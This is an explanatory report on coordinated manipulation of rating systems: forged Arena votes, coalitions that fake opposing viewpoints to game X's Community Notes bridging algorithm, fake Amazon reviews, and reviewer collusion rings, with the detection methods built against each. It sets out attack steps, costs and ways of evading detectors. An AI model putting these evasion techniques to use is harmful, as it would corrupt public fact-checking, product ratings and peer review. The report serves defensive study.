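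How the guarantee applies to strategic prompting depends on whether a group's sincere votes on Hungarian prompts count as forged. If they do, the tolerance covers them like any other forged votes. If they count as normal use, the certificate may be correct that A did better on the prompts people submitted, even though A would lose on the usual mix.

Each certificate uses only the votes between the two models it compares, so rigging other battles can't affect it. This makes forging slow for anyone who has to vote through the website. If the site drew evenly from 129 models, a given pair would appear on average once in 8,256 battles, and casting 200 forged votes on it would take about 1.7 million battles. Arena shows closely matched models together more often, which would reduce that number. Someone who could write directly to the vote database wouldn't have to start any battles.

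## Community Notes: coordinated raters who appear to disagree

A model on Arena gains from every extra vote, whoever casts it, but Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, gives little weight to support from only one side. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X displays a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. A coalition that wants to get a note published therefore has to make its members look like people who usually disagree.

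Researchers use the term "bridging algorithm" for software that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Meta has adopted X's version, and TikTok and Google run similar programmes. Of the 1.85 million notes that contributors had written on X by January 2025, 7.9% had "helpful" status and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

### Separating quality from viewpoint

The algorithm uses matrix factorization, a method that explains a large and mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each item. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for the rating that rater u should give to note n:

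predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

An actual rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The terms mean the following:

- μ is the average level of all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's generosity.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a single scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings.
- f_n is the note's viewpoint on the same scale. The product f_u × f_n is positive when rater and note lean the same way.
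- i_n is the note's score, meaning the support that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains.

The scale usually corresponds to political orientation, although the algorithm's input doesn't include anyone's politics. To be published, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5.

The algorithm chooses the numbers that best reproduce the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on a note's score is five times the penalty on its viewpoint, so when either could explain a note's support, the algorithm tends to attribute the support to viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on the score has the same effect as adding about nine neutral "ghost ratings" to every note. A new note therefore needs about 14 ratings to pass, even if raters of average generosity on both sides all find it helpful.

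For an average rater, μ and i_u add up to about 0.34, so "helpful" is 0.66 above the starting point and "not helpful" is 0.34 below it. Suppose 100 such raters judge a note, 80 of them with a viewpoint of +0.5 and 20 with a viewpoint of −0.5. With the raters' own numbers held fixed, the result depends on who likes the note:

| Who chose "helpful" | Share "helpful" | Note's viewpoint | Note's score |
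|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 on one side, none of the 20 on the other | 80% | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 | 80% | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Only the second note passes. The algorithm attributes most of the first note's support to the raters' viewpoint and little to the note itself. More votes from the same side would raise its score only slightly. If only people at +0.5 rate a note and they all choose "helpful", its score is 0.24 after 20 ratings and never exceeds 0.29.

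### Fabricated agreement

X infers its raters' viewpoints from their rating histories, and Selvam and colleagues show that a coalition can exploit this in two phases. Its accounts first rate other notes in ways that place them on different sides of the viewpoint scale. Then they all support the same target note, and the algorithm counts their coordinated support as agreement between people with opposing views. In a simulation, 100 accounts that had each rated 100 notes ended up with inferred viewpoints spread between −0.4 and 0.4.

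The one-sided note above has 20 supporters at +0.5 and a score of 0.24. Four more supporters at +0.5 would raise the score only to 0.25, but four who appear to disagree with the first 20 on other notes, at −0.4, would raise it to 0.41, enough to pass.

To find out how many real notes were this vulnerable, the researchers estimated how many well-placed ratings each note would need to reach 0.40. They studied notes less than two weeks old because X locks the status of older ones.

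| Note's score before the attack | Share that fewer than 10 ratings could push over the threshold: viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Same, viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lowest half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that the coalition can place accounts anywhere on the scale. The simulated accounts reached only the narrower range, for which the figure is 7.0%. A below-median note is also not necessarily bad, since a low score can mean that few people have rated it. The attack failed on notes that raters had clearly rejected, so it works best on notes that already have some support.

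Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting a note costs $30.50, before accounting for any other safeguards. Ten accounts need verified phone numbers, at about $3 a month each, and ten ratings take about 50 cents' worth of time. The estimate is too low for a coalition that wants to promote a single note, because it leaves out the time spent building rating histories, which would add about $50 at 100 ratings per account. X also requires accounts to be six months old before they can rate. But a coalition can reuse its accounts, which spreads these costs over many notes.

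### How a "not helpful" rating can raise a score

A member of the coalition may not even have to rate the target "helpful". The algorithm in effect fits a straight line to a graph with raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis and their ratings, adjusted for generosity, on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero, the centre of the scale, is the note's score.

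If one rater at +1 joins the same 20 supporters at +0.5 and chooses "not helpful", the line has to come down at the far right, so its slope falls from 0.61 to 0.41. The flatter line is higher at the centre, so the note's score rises from 0.24 to 0.28. If the same rater had chosen "helpful", the score would have risen only to 0.25.

This makes some sense, because if people on one side like a note but someone further out on that side rejects it, their shared viewpoint explains the support less well, so the algorithm attributes more of it to the note itself. The effect occurs only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is further out in the same direction. Selvam and colleagues call it "arguably an undesirable property" and expect that exploiting it will rarely be an attacker's best choice. Still, an investigator who searches for accounts that all gave the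 target the same rating could miss a member of the coordinated group.

### Safeguards that examine the accounts

The calculations above cover only the matrix factorization. X runs several other checks, and Selvam and colleagues assess how each affects this attack. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes and a fifth was an intern there, so they know the safeguards in detail but also have an interest in how well the safeguards appear to work.

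Requiring a minimum level of support from both sides is the least effective check against this coalition. X requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters with positive viewpoints and four from raters with negative ones. This can stop a one-sided campaign, but a coalition with accounts on both sides meets the requirement by design, or needs only a few extra ratings.

X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score is too low, the note has to collect more ratings. This check affects a coalition only if its accounts rate heavily. In the X data used in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 1.15 million raters gave about 133 million ratings, an average of 115 each. An account with 100 past ratings and a few on target notes would be far below the top 0.1%.

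Correlated rater detection, the check that best fits the attack, looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes unusually often. X can then discard their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes' scores change most.

This check has to consider which notes the accounts rate, as well as how often they agree. Coalition members on opposite sides of the scale disagree about many of the notes in their histories, so a test for excessive agreement might classify them as independent. Their choice of notes is harder to disguise. If two unrelated people each independently choose 1% of 1,000 notes to rate, they will have on average 0.1 notes in common. If a coalition uses the same ten accounts on 20 of those notes, every pair of those accounts has at least 20 in common. Honest raters also overlap more than chance predicts, because many of them see the same popular posts,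 but they seldom overlap on 20 obscure notes.

An attack on a single target leaves almost no such pattern. Evidence accumulates when the coalition reuses its accounts, as with fake product reviews. The coalition can rotate accounts so that few pairs often rate the same notes, but it then needs more accounts, which are the most expensive part of the attack.

X could also compare an account with other raters who share its viewpoint. If an account at −0.4 rates a note "helpful" and 15 of the 16 other raters near −0.4 reject it, the account's rating doesn't fit its apparent politics. One such rating means little, but an account that breaks with its side only when nine particular opponents support the same note is suspicious. In the earlier example, though, nobody else on that side had rated the note, so X would have no ratings to compare. A few fabricated ratings have the most influence on notes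 like that one.

### Giving more weight to raters who track quality

After the algorithm removes generosity and viewpoint from the ratings, it gives every rater equal influence on a note's score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes replacing i_n in the formula with ρ_u × i_n, where ρ_u measures how closely a rater's remaining preferences follow the estimated quality of notes. A rater whose ratings depend entirely on politics or chance would have a ρ_u near zero and little influence on the score.

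They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. It matched the existing model's accuracy on heavily rated notes with 26–40% fewer ratings. When they added simulated coalitions that attacked notes from the opposing side, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under the existing model. In fully simulated data, ρ_u separated good raters from bad ones with an AUC above 0.94.

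The coalition in *Gaming Consensus* would be a harder test. Its accounts establish their apparent viewpoints by rating ordinary notes much as honest people with those viewpoints would, which includes preferring better notes. They could therefore earn a normal ρ_u, and would lose it only if they gave false ratings often enough to affect their record.

Goyal and colleagues also point out a weakness that raters can exploit without any rating history. The algorithm treats new raters as neutral until it has enough ratings to place them. It can't attribute a neutral rater's support to viewpoint, so that support counts in full towards the note's score. The assumption prevents wild guesses about people with few ratings, but it also means that the algorithm treats new partisan raters as neutral.

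### Ratings that the coalition does not volunteer

All these checks examine ratings that the coalition chose to give. Contributors can normally rate any note, so ten accounts can all rate the same one. X now also uses ratings it solicits, for example by notifying contributors. Laprevotte describes the process as occasionally showing people notes at random and marking the resulting ratings in the public data.

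In population sample filtering, X calculates a note's score from all its ratings and again from the solicited ones alone. If the two scores differ too much, X does not give the note "helpful" status. Selvam and colleagues developed this check in response to the attack, and X deployed it before they published the paper.

The coalition can control what its accounts say but not which accounts X asks. If X asked 40 of its 1.15 million raters at random about a note, the chance of including any of a coalition's ten accounts would be about 1 in 2,900. The answers would therefore almost always show how the note scores without the coalition's ratings. Random assignment of reviewers protects conferences from collusion for the same reason.

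To influence the solicited score, a coalition needs enough accounts for some to be chosen by chance. Selvam and colleagues use a cost model to estimate that if X solicited ratings from 1% of contributors, the coalition would need 100 times as many accounts. At $3 per account, getting ten selected would cost about $3,000 instead of $30. They do not report how many manipulated notes the filter has stopped or how many honest ones it has held back.

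Solicited ratings are also scarce. Laprevotte compared the notes that two alternative publication rules would add to those X publishes, and graded the ones with at least three solicited ratings. Only 635 of 11,498 notes in one group and 3,368 of 11,680 in the other had enough. Even then, a score based on three people is a weak check, and waiting for more ratings would delay notes that already tend to appear after most people have seen the post.

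The two scores can also differ without manipulation. People who rate a note unprompted have usually come across the post in their own feed, and may know or care more about the subject than people X asks at random. The filter can also only withhold notes, so it doesn't help when a coalition votes down a good one.

### Suppressing notes

The documented campaigns against Community Notes have tried to remove notes rather than publish them. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* reports an apparently coordinated effort that reduced the number of visible notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. It is unclear who was behind the effort. The outlet says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

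Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a more open campaign. A note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The person who had made the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful". The note lost its status about a day later. Journalists found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, since publication attracts new ratings from everyone and some notes lose their status without any campaign. If the same subscribers answered many of the appeals, correlated rater detection could pick up the pattern in their ratings, although some of them may sincerely have disliked the notes.

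Truong and colleagues simulated a much larger campaign in November 2025. They ran X's open-source algorithm on artificial data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes of known quality. A coalition rated honestly except on good notes from one side, which it voted down. When the coalition made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published none of the good notes it targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. Depending on how the honest raters behaved, a coalition of 5–19% of raters was enough to suppress 90% of its targets. The coalition needed the most members when honest raters were not polarized and chose notes to rate regardless of viewpoint.

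X already had a filter for unreliable raters, which removes people whose ratings match the algorithm's verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. It worked when there were few bad raters. In a version of the simulation where they voted down good notes from both sides, the filter failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because by then they were changing the verdicts against which their ratings were checked. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness when a bloc controls the majority. Even a small coalition can benefit, because each note it gets published or suppressed counts as a correct rating for its members.

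A campaign on this scale would leave a visible trace. In the simulation, the algorithm went from publishing about 20% of the targeted side's notes to publishing 1%, while it published a slightly larger share of the other side's. A platform could watch for such a gap, but it would need to know which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's own estimates became less accurate during the attack.

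### Ten ratings or a fifth of all raters

*Gaming Consensus* counts the false ratings an attack needs on one note, which is fewer than ten. Truong and colleagues' figure, a fifth of raters, is much larger because it counts the members of a coalition that suppresses all the good notes on one side. On X, that would be about 230,000 people.

Measured per note, the two results are much closer. The simulated notes had 92 ratings each on average, so a coalition of 20% of raters supplied about 18 of them. The simulation distributed raters among notes at random, so placing 18 false ratings on a typical note required about 2,150 coalition members. A coalition that can choose which notes to rate needs only one account per rating. The results still differ because Selvam and colleagues looked for the notes that were easiest to move and gave each false rating the most effective viewpoint, while the simulated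 coalition had ordinary viewpoints and had to defeat both easy and difficult notes.

This comparison also explains why solicited ratings are so useful. Members of a real coalition cannot choose which notes they are asked to rate, just as members of the simulated one could not.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a different publication rule, mainly to publish good notes sooner. It keeps X's estimates of raters' generosity and viewpoints but replaces the note's score with eight figures, four for each side of the scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the centre.

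The rule then publishes a note only if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on all eight of these figures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. The note must also have a minimum amount of support, and it fails if any rejected note had evidence at least as strong as its own on every figure. Finally, it must still pass if one more rater opposes it as strongly as possible.

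Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. Combined with X's existing system, the rule would have published 39% more notes. To check their quality, Laprevotte used the solicited ratings, which the rule had not used. People rated the added notes "helpful" 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's system published and 90.8% for all the notes X published.

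A second simulation measured how small coalitions of established accounts could affect individual notes. "Combined" means that X publishes a note if either its existing algorithm or the new rule accepts it.

| Accounts | Unpublished notes promoted: existing | Combined | Published notes suppressed: existing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Up to 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 66.4% | 52.5% |
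| Up to 10 | 18.3% | 48.0% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
| Up to 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

Under the existing algorithm, suppressing a note is far easier than promoting one. Notes usually go public soon after they cross the threshold, and in Laprevotte's reconstruction the median published note had a score of only 0.416, so one hostile rating could be enough to suppress it. X partly protects against this by letting some published notes keep their status until their score falls below 0.39. The reconstruction is approximate and leaves out several of X's other filters, so its percentages are better for comparing the two systems than for predicting what would happen on X.

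When the systems are combined, a note has to pass only one of them. This makes it easier for a coalition to promote a note but harder to suppress one, since the coalition has to defeat it under both. The new rule also removes the ghost ratings, which had forced a coalition to supply more support. It requires evidence from both sides, but this doesn't compensate for the removal because accounts with fabricated viewpoints can supply that evidence.

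Laprevotte also tested adding a condition that a note must still pass after losing its strongest possible supporting rating. This reduced the share of notes that five accounts could promote from 17.7% to 11.9%, but raised the share that one account could suppress from 5.6% to 8.3%. It also reduced the number of notes that the rule added to X's own from 35,945 to 19,927.

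## Amazon reviews: distorted rating distributions and reused accounts

Correlated rater detection on Community Notes looks for accounts that rate the same notes. Researchers have long used similar methods against fake product ratings and fake Facebook likes, and manipulators have learned to spread out their activity to avoid detection. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) instead first measure how far an item's ratings depart from their usual distribution, then look at which accounts took part. They tested this by inserting simulated coalitions into historical Amazon reviews.

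### Looking for accounts that act alike

Recommender systems use past ratings to suggest products. In a shilling attack, a manipulator creates accounts that rate a target product very high or very low. Each account also rates randomly chosen "filler" items to pass as a normal user (*Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals*, 2019). According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), early attackers built these accounts from fixed templates, and defenders could detect the accounts once they had worked out the pattern.

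One detector searched for groups of accounts with unusually similar ratings, but it became less effective when attackers made their accounts less alike. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) contrasts this detector with methods that check each item for an abnormal rating distribution. Those methods don't depend on how the attacker builds accounts, but they rely on the false ratings arriving within a short time.

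Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, searched Facebook for "lockstep" behaviour, in which a group of users all like the same pages at around the same times. They reasoned that attackers have to reuse the same few accounts on many pages because accounts are hard to obtain. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to logins, photo uploads and other actions. Their system, SynchroTrap, matches two accounts' actions if they share a target or an internet address and occur within, for example, an hour of each other. It then groups accounts that match often over a week.

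In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and judged at least 99% of the accounts malicious. To avoid false alarms, the system kept only groups of more than 200 accounts, so it would have missed smaller groups.

Attackers can avoid matches by spreading their actions over time or over more targets. Cao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one target without matching too closely, but with one-hour windows over a week, the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, too high to restrict any attacker. In practice, spreading out is difficult because it takes more time and resources, and attackers' customers often set deadlines.

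Some sellers of fake likes do make their accounts behave like ordinary users. Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms*, bought likes for empty Facebook pages and tested whether a clustering algorithm could separate the sellers' accounts from ordinary ones. For American accounts from AuthenticLikes, which delivered its likes in bursts, 98% of the accounts the algorithm flagged were fake. For BoostLikes, which delivered gradually and whose accounts also liked popular pages, only 47% were, because the algorithm flagged 588 of the 606 ordinary accounts along with all 523 from BoostLikes. The researchers lacked the exact times of most likes, so Facebook's own tools may have done better. BoostLikes charged $190 for 1,000 American likes, while its three competitors charged $60 to $95.

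*Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (Dutta and Chakraborty, 2020) describes colluders who are real people, mix genuine activity with activity arranged through a black market, and do not act in sync. A detector that looks for accounts acting in lockstep would miss such a group, although the group can still change a product's ratings.

### Evidence first, identities second

Guo and colleagues divide each item's ratings into intervals, such as 30 consecutive ratings. For each interval t, they calculate

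d_t = W₁(H_t, H_ref) − b(n_t).

H_t is the share of the interval's ratings at each star level, and H_ref is the item's usual shares. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of stars by which the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between H_t and H_ref in four shares: ratings at one star, at two stars or fewer, at three or fewer, and at four or fewer.

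The last term, b(n_t), is the average distance that chance alone would produce with n_t honest ratings. Thirty honest ratings almost never match the reference exactly, so W₁ is positive even without manipulation. If a platform added up the raw distances, every active account would gradually come to look suspicious. In a simulation with no coalition, the raw distance averaged 0.045 per interval, while the corrected evidence averaged almost zero.

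So far the calculation has used no account names. Only after fixing d_t does the platform add it up for each account:

S_u = Σ a_{u,t} × d_t,

where a_{u,t} is the number of ratings that account u gave in interval t. This order guards against circular reasoning, because an investigator can't treat ratings as abnormal on the grounds that suspected accounts gave them.

Suppose items A and B both usually get 10% one-star, 10% two-star, 10% three-star, 20% four-star and 50% five-star ratings. For 30 ratings, b is then 0.24. A coalition promotes A in January and B in February, and each item gets 30 ratings a month.

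| Interval | Number of ratings, from one star to five | W₁ | Evidence d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in January, B in February | 1, 1, 1, 3, 24 | 0.70 | +0.46 |
| A in February, B in January | 3, 4, 3, 6, 14 | 0.10 | −0.14 |

Three accounts each rate both items once:

| Account | Rated A in | Rated B in | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition member | January (+0.46) | February (+0.46) | +0.92 |
| First honest reviewer | January (+0.46) | January (−0.14) | +0.32 |
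| Second honest reviewer | February (−0.14) | January (−0.14) | −0.28 |

All three accounts are equally active, so counting their reviews would not distinguish them. The first honest reviewer has a positive score only because they rated A in the same month as the coalition. The formula does not use the star rating an account gave, so this reviewer would score +0.32 even if they had given A its only one-star rating that month. Guo and colleagues therefore present the score as a way to choose accounts for investigation, and stress that a high score does not prove intent.

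### When coalition accounts stand out

The score can single out coalition members only if they reuse their accounts, and if those accounts appear in distorted intervals more often than equally active honest ones. Guo and colleagues derive the average gap between the two groups' scores. If we ignore the effect of an account's own rating on the evidence, it is

gap = T × q × (1 − p) × (μ₁ − μ₀).

T is the number of intervals, q is the share of intervals in which an account takes part, and p is the share in which the coalition is active. The average evidence is μ₁ when the coalition is active and μ₀ when it is not. The formula assumes that coalition accounts do nothing between attacks and that honest people don't react to the attacks.

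If the coalition is always active, p is 1 and the gap disappears, because honest accounts are also active only in distorted intervals. In a simulation with 2,000 coalition accounts and 20,000 equally active honest ones, the score had a ROC AUC of 1.000 when the coalition was active 20% of the time. The AUC fell to 0.926 at 80%, 0.742 at 90% and 0.507 at 100%. When a permanently active coalition used each account half as often as honest people used theirs, the AUC was 0.103, so the score usually ranked honest accounts as more suspicious.

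Sellers of fake likes seem to reuse accounts. In most of the sellers' campaigns that Ikram and colleagues studied, the median account had liked between 1,200 and 1,800 pages, compared with 34 for an ordinary user. For BoostLikes, the seller that was hardest to detect, the median was only 63.

### Simulated coalitions in real reviews

Guo and colleagues used Amazon's home and kitchen category, where 31,247 items had at least 300 usable reviews. The first 120 ratings of each item served as its reference. In each of 30 runs, the researchers sampled 2,000 items, chose an interval of 30 later ratings for each, and changed six of these ratings from below five stars to five. They then assigned the 12,000 false ratings to invented accounts, varying the number of items per account while keeping the ratings the same.

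| Items rated by each coalition account | Coalition accounts | AUC of the evidence score | AUC of a simple count of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 750 | 0.797 | 1.000 |

Reusing accounts makes the same attack easier to trace, but in this comparison counting each account's ratings works far better. The real reviewers in the attacked intervals appeared there only 1.003 times on average, so any account that appeared twice stood out.

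To remove this advantage, the researchers paired each coalition account with an invented honest account that reviewed the same eight items at the same times, in a copy of the data without the attack. Activity then could not distinguish the two groups (AUC 0.500), while the evidence score reached 0.744. Leaving out each account's own rating raised this to 0.779, so the score does not just detect an account's own effect on the distribution. The matched test gave 0.794 in the electronics category.

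A platform has no attack-free copy of its data, so another experiment is closer to real use. The researchers hid 1,500 coalition accounts, each with eight ratings, among about 1.68 million real ones. An investigator working down the list of evidence scores would have to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the coalition, and about 15% of the accounts inspected would be coalition accounts. With a list sorted by activity, the investigator would have to inspect only 907. Activity can't separate coalition accounts from real accounts that also have exactly eight ratings, but the median coalition account had a higher evidence score than 92.6% of those real accounts. A cut-off that flagged the top 5% of those real accounts would catch 43% of the coalition. Nobody had checked the real accounts, so some of them may also have been dishonest.

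In another matched test, the researchers changed the shape of the distribution without changing its average, for example by turning two three-star ratings into a one and a five. A check on the average rating could not detect this, but the score based on W₁ had an AUC of 0.909. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the share of ratings at each star level and ignores the distance between levels, had an AUC of 0.967. A coalition that wants to raise a product's average would have no reason to attack this way, so the result is more informative about the sensitivity of the two measures than about likely manipulation.

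The evidence score can also be combined with a search for accounts that repeatedly rate the same items. Guo and colleagues built a mixed population in which half the coalition accounts gave false ratings but did not work in fixed teams, while the other half worked in teams of six but left the ratings unchanged. The evidence score alone had an AUC of 0.624, the search alone had 0.750, and the two together had 0.874. Much of this gain comes from the design, since each measure was useless on one half of the coalition. Real coalitions may both distort ratings and work in teams, or may do neither visibly.

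### Disposable accounts and moving references

If a coalition uses each account only once, the platform can't add up evidence across repeated uses of an account. In the first row of the reuse table, the items' ratings are as distorted as in every other row, but the accounts are indistinguishable from honest ones. The same applies to a single attack, or to accounts that the platform can't link to the same person. The platform could still correct or freeze the distorted rating without knowing who was responsible.

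Reused accounts can also escape detection if the reference is out of date. In the last 60 of each item's 300 ratings, which included no planted ratings, the evidence averaged +0.104 per interval after corrections for chance and for the short reference history. The planted attack added an average of 0.076. An honest person who rated eight such items would therefore collect about 0.83 from drift, while the attack added 0.61 to the score of a coalition account with eight ratings. A platform that used one threshold for everyone would mostly flag active customers.

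Some attacks make an item look more normal. Among items with at least nine ratings below five stars in both candidate intervals, changing three of those ratings to five stars gave an AUC of 0.182 and changing six gave 0.514. The score worked well only when nine were changed, with an AUC of 0.838. Many of these items had probably become less popular than their history suggested, so the first few false ratings moved them back towards the reference. Suppose a kettle used to get 15 five-star ratings in every 30, but a cheaper design has reduced this to nine. Six bought five-star ratings would restore the old distribution, and the check would not flag the kettle.

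Honest people can also get high scores because of their shopping habits. In each attacked interval, 24 of the 30 ratings were genuine, and everyone who gave one had the same evidence added to their score as the coalition did. This averages out over many unrelated items, but someone who often buys from a category full of fake reviews would keep rating items during distorted intervals. Guo and colleagues recommend combining the score with independent evidence and human review, and giving no score where the reference is poor.

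### Using the method on annotation data

A developer would need a lasting identifier for each annotator, as in MultiPref, where annotators averaged roughly 180 judgments each. But each preference pair there has too few judgments for a useful distribution. The developer would have to pool related pairs, such as all comparisons between two models on one topic, and would need a record long enough to serve as a reference. On Amazon, shortening the reference from 120 ratings to 60 lowered the AUC in the matched test from 0.744 to 0.618.

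If annotators only choose between A and B, W₁ is the change in A's share of the votes. If A usually wins 60% of votes and wins 70 of the next 100, the distance is 0.10. Chance accounts for about 0.04, which leaves 0.06 as evidence. With two options, the distribution can't change shape without its average changing, so the method's best results on Amazon could not carry over. Developers who collect answers on a five-point or eight-point scale would therefore have to keep them in that form.

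The reference also has to describe the same thing as the new votes. If a company improves its chatbot, honest votes will differ from the old record, and evidence of manipulation will build up against everyone who rates the new version. The company could start a new reference for each version, but a coalition active from the first day would then help shape that reference.

If a developer assigns tasks at random, the score will barely separate coalition members from honest annotators, because both will get distorted batches almost equally often. The method is better suited to public feedback, where people choose what to rate and a coalition's accounts can concentrate on its targets.

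## Conference peer review: reviewers who trade bids and scores

Many large computer science conferences ask reviewers which papers they would like to review, but don't let them choose freely. Many reviewers have also submitted papers, so two of them can request each other's papers and exchange high scores. In simulations, tests of the requests catch few such pairs. Tests of the scores work much better, but only against much larger groups.

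### How a bid becomes an assignment

Reviewers browse titles and abstracts and "bid" by marking how much they want to review each paper. Software scores each pairing of reviewer and paper by combining the bid with a text match, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own work. It then finds the assignment with the highest total score that gives every paper enough reviewers without overloading any reviewer.

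Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, describe how one large AI conference matched 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers. The software raised each text match to a power that depended on the bid:

| Bid | Power | Score if the text match is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.63 |
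| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| Not willing | 20 | Almost 0 |

An eager bidder with a text match of 0.5 therefore scores higher than a reviewer with a match of 0.8 who did not bid. Bidding takes little effort, and the software has no way to verify that the interest is genuine.

Conference organisers call it a two-cycle when two people review each other's papers. Two-cycles can arise innocently in a small field, but in August 2026 the organisers of the next AAAI conference wrote that they had received evidence of people arranging them outside the reviewing system (AAAI, 2026).

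*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public social media posts in which reviewers look for strangers to trade with. The posts name a conference and usually a research area, and offer to bid on a partner's paper and give it a high score in return for the same. The paper presents three threads, paraphrased to protect identities, but does not estimate how many people take part. Because the partners have never worked together, a conference's conflict-of-interest checks don't stop them from reviewing each other's papers.

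### Why a one-time deal should collapse

Xing and Brian model the bargain as a game. Let b be the value of receiving an inflated review, e the extra effort of writing a convincing one, and s the expected penalty, meaning the chance of detection times the punishment. Once the conference has assigned both partners to each other's papers, each of them faces these payoffs:

| | Partner inflates | Partner is honest |
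|---|---|---|
| Reviewer inflates | b − s − e | −s − e |
| Reviewer is honest | b | 0 |

By reviewing honestly, a reviewer saves s + e whatever the partner does. A larger b doesn't change this, because b depends only on the partner's review. Two strangers who expect to meet only once should therefore both review honestly. Knowing this, neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper, reveal which paper is theirs, or answer the post.

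Repetition can rescue the deal. Major conferences have deadlines every two to three months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and members of a recruitment group can name anyone who cheats a partner. The partnership can then last if

δ ≥ (s + e)/b + c/(ρb).

Here δ is the weight a colluder gives to the next conference relative to this one, including the chance that the partnership continues. The colluder loses c by using a bid on the partner's paper, and the bid leads to the assignment with probability ρ.

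Suppose each inflated review has a 10% chance of detection and ρ is 0.31, with the paper's assumed values of 5b for the punishment, 0.02b for the bid and 0.85 for δ. If writing a review by hand takes effort equal to 0.40b, the right-hand side is 0.96 and the partnership fails. If a language model cuts that effort to 0.08b, the right-hand side falls to 0.64 and the partnership can last. These values are assumptions, but the example shows how reducing the effort of writing reviews can make collusion stable when nothing else has changed.

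Someone also has to be the first to reveal which submission is theirs, which gives a stranger evidence to send to the organisers. With the paper's default values, this is worthwhile only if the stranger is at least 57% likely to be a genuine colluder.

The model assumes that an author can tell when a partner was assigned to the paper and reviewed it honestly. This assumption favours colluders, because reviewers are normally anonymous and an author who receives three ordinary reviews may not know whether the partner wrote one of them. A security flaw removed this uncertainty for many authors in November 2025, when people scraped and circulated the names of authors and reviewers for more than ten thousand papers, 45% of those at another AI conference. The conference's organiser, ICLR (2025), immediately received reports of possible attempts at collusion.

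### Searching the bids

Conference organisers have used simple bid checks for years. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) reports that the organisers of AAAI's 2021 conference looked for reviewers who placed at least 40% of their positive bids on one author's papers, or who exchanged positive bids with an author. They ignored all bids from reviewers who showed a substantial pattern of this kind. They tolerated some false positives, which are less serious when a reviewer loses their bids than when a reviewer is publicly accused.

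Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether more advanced searches could identify colluders in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*. They added groups of colluders to two sets of conference bids, one mostly real and one synthetic, and ran algorithms that look for groups whose members bid on each other's papers unusually often. One of these algorithms was built to find fake product reviews. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's output overlapped with the true group by at most 31% on average. If the algorithm had named ten people, about five would have been colluders. Groups that escaped detection got a member assigned to as many as 30% of their papers in one dataset and 24% in the other. Detection was difficult partly because honest specialists in the same field also bid heavily on each other's papers.

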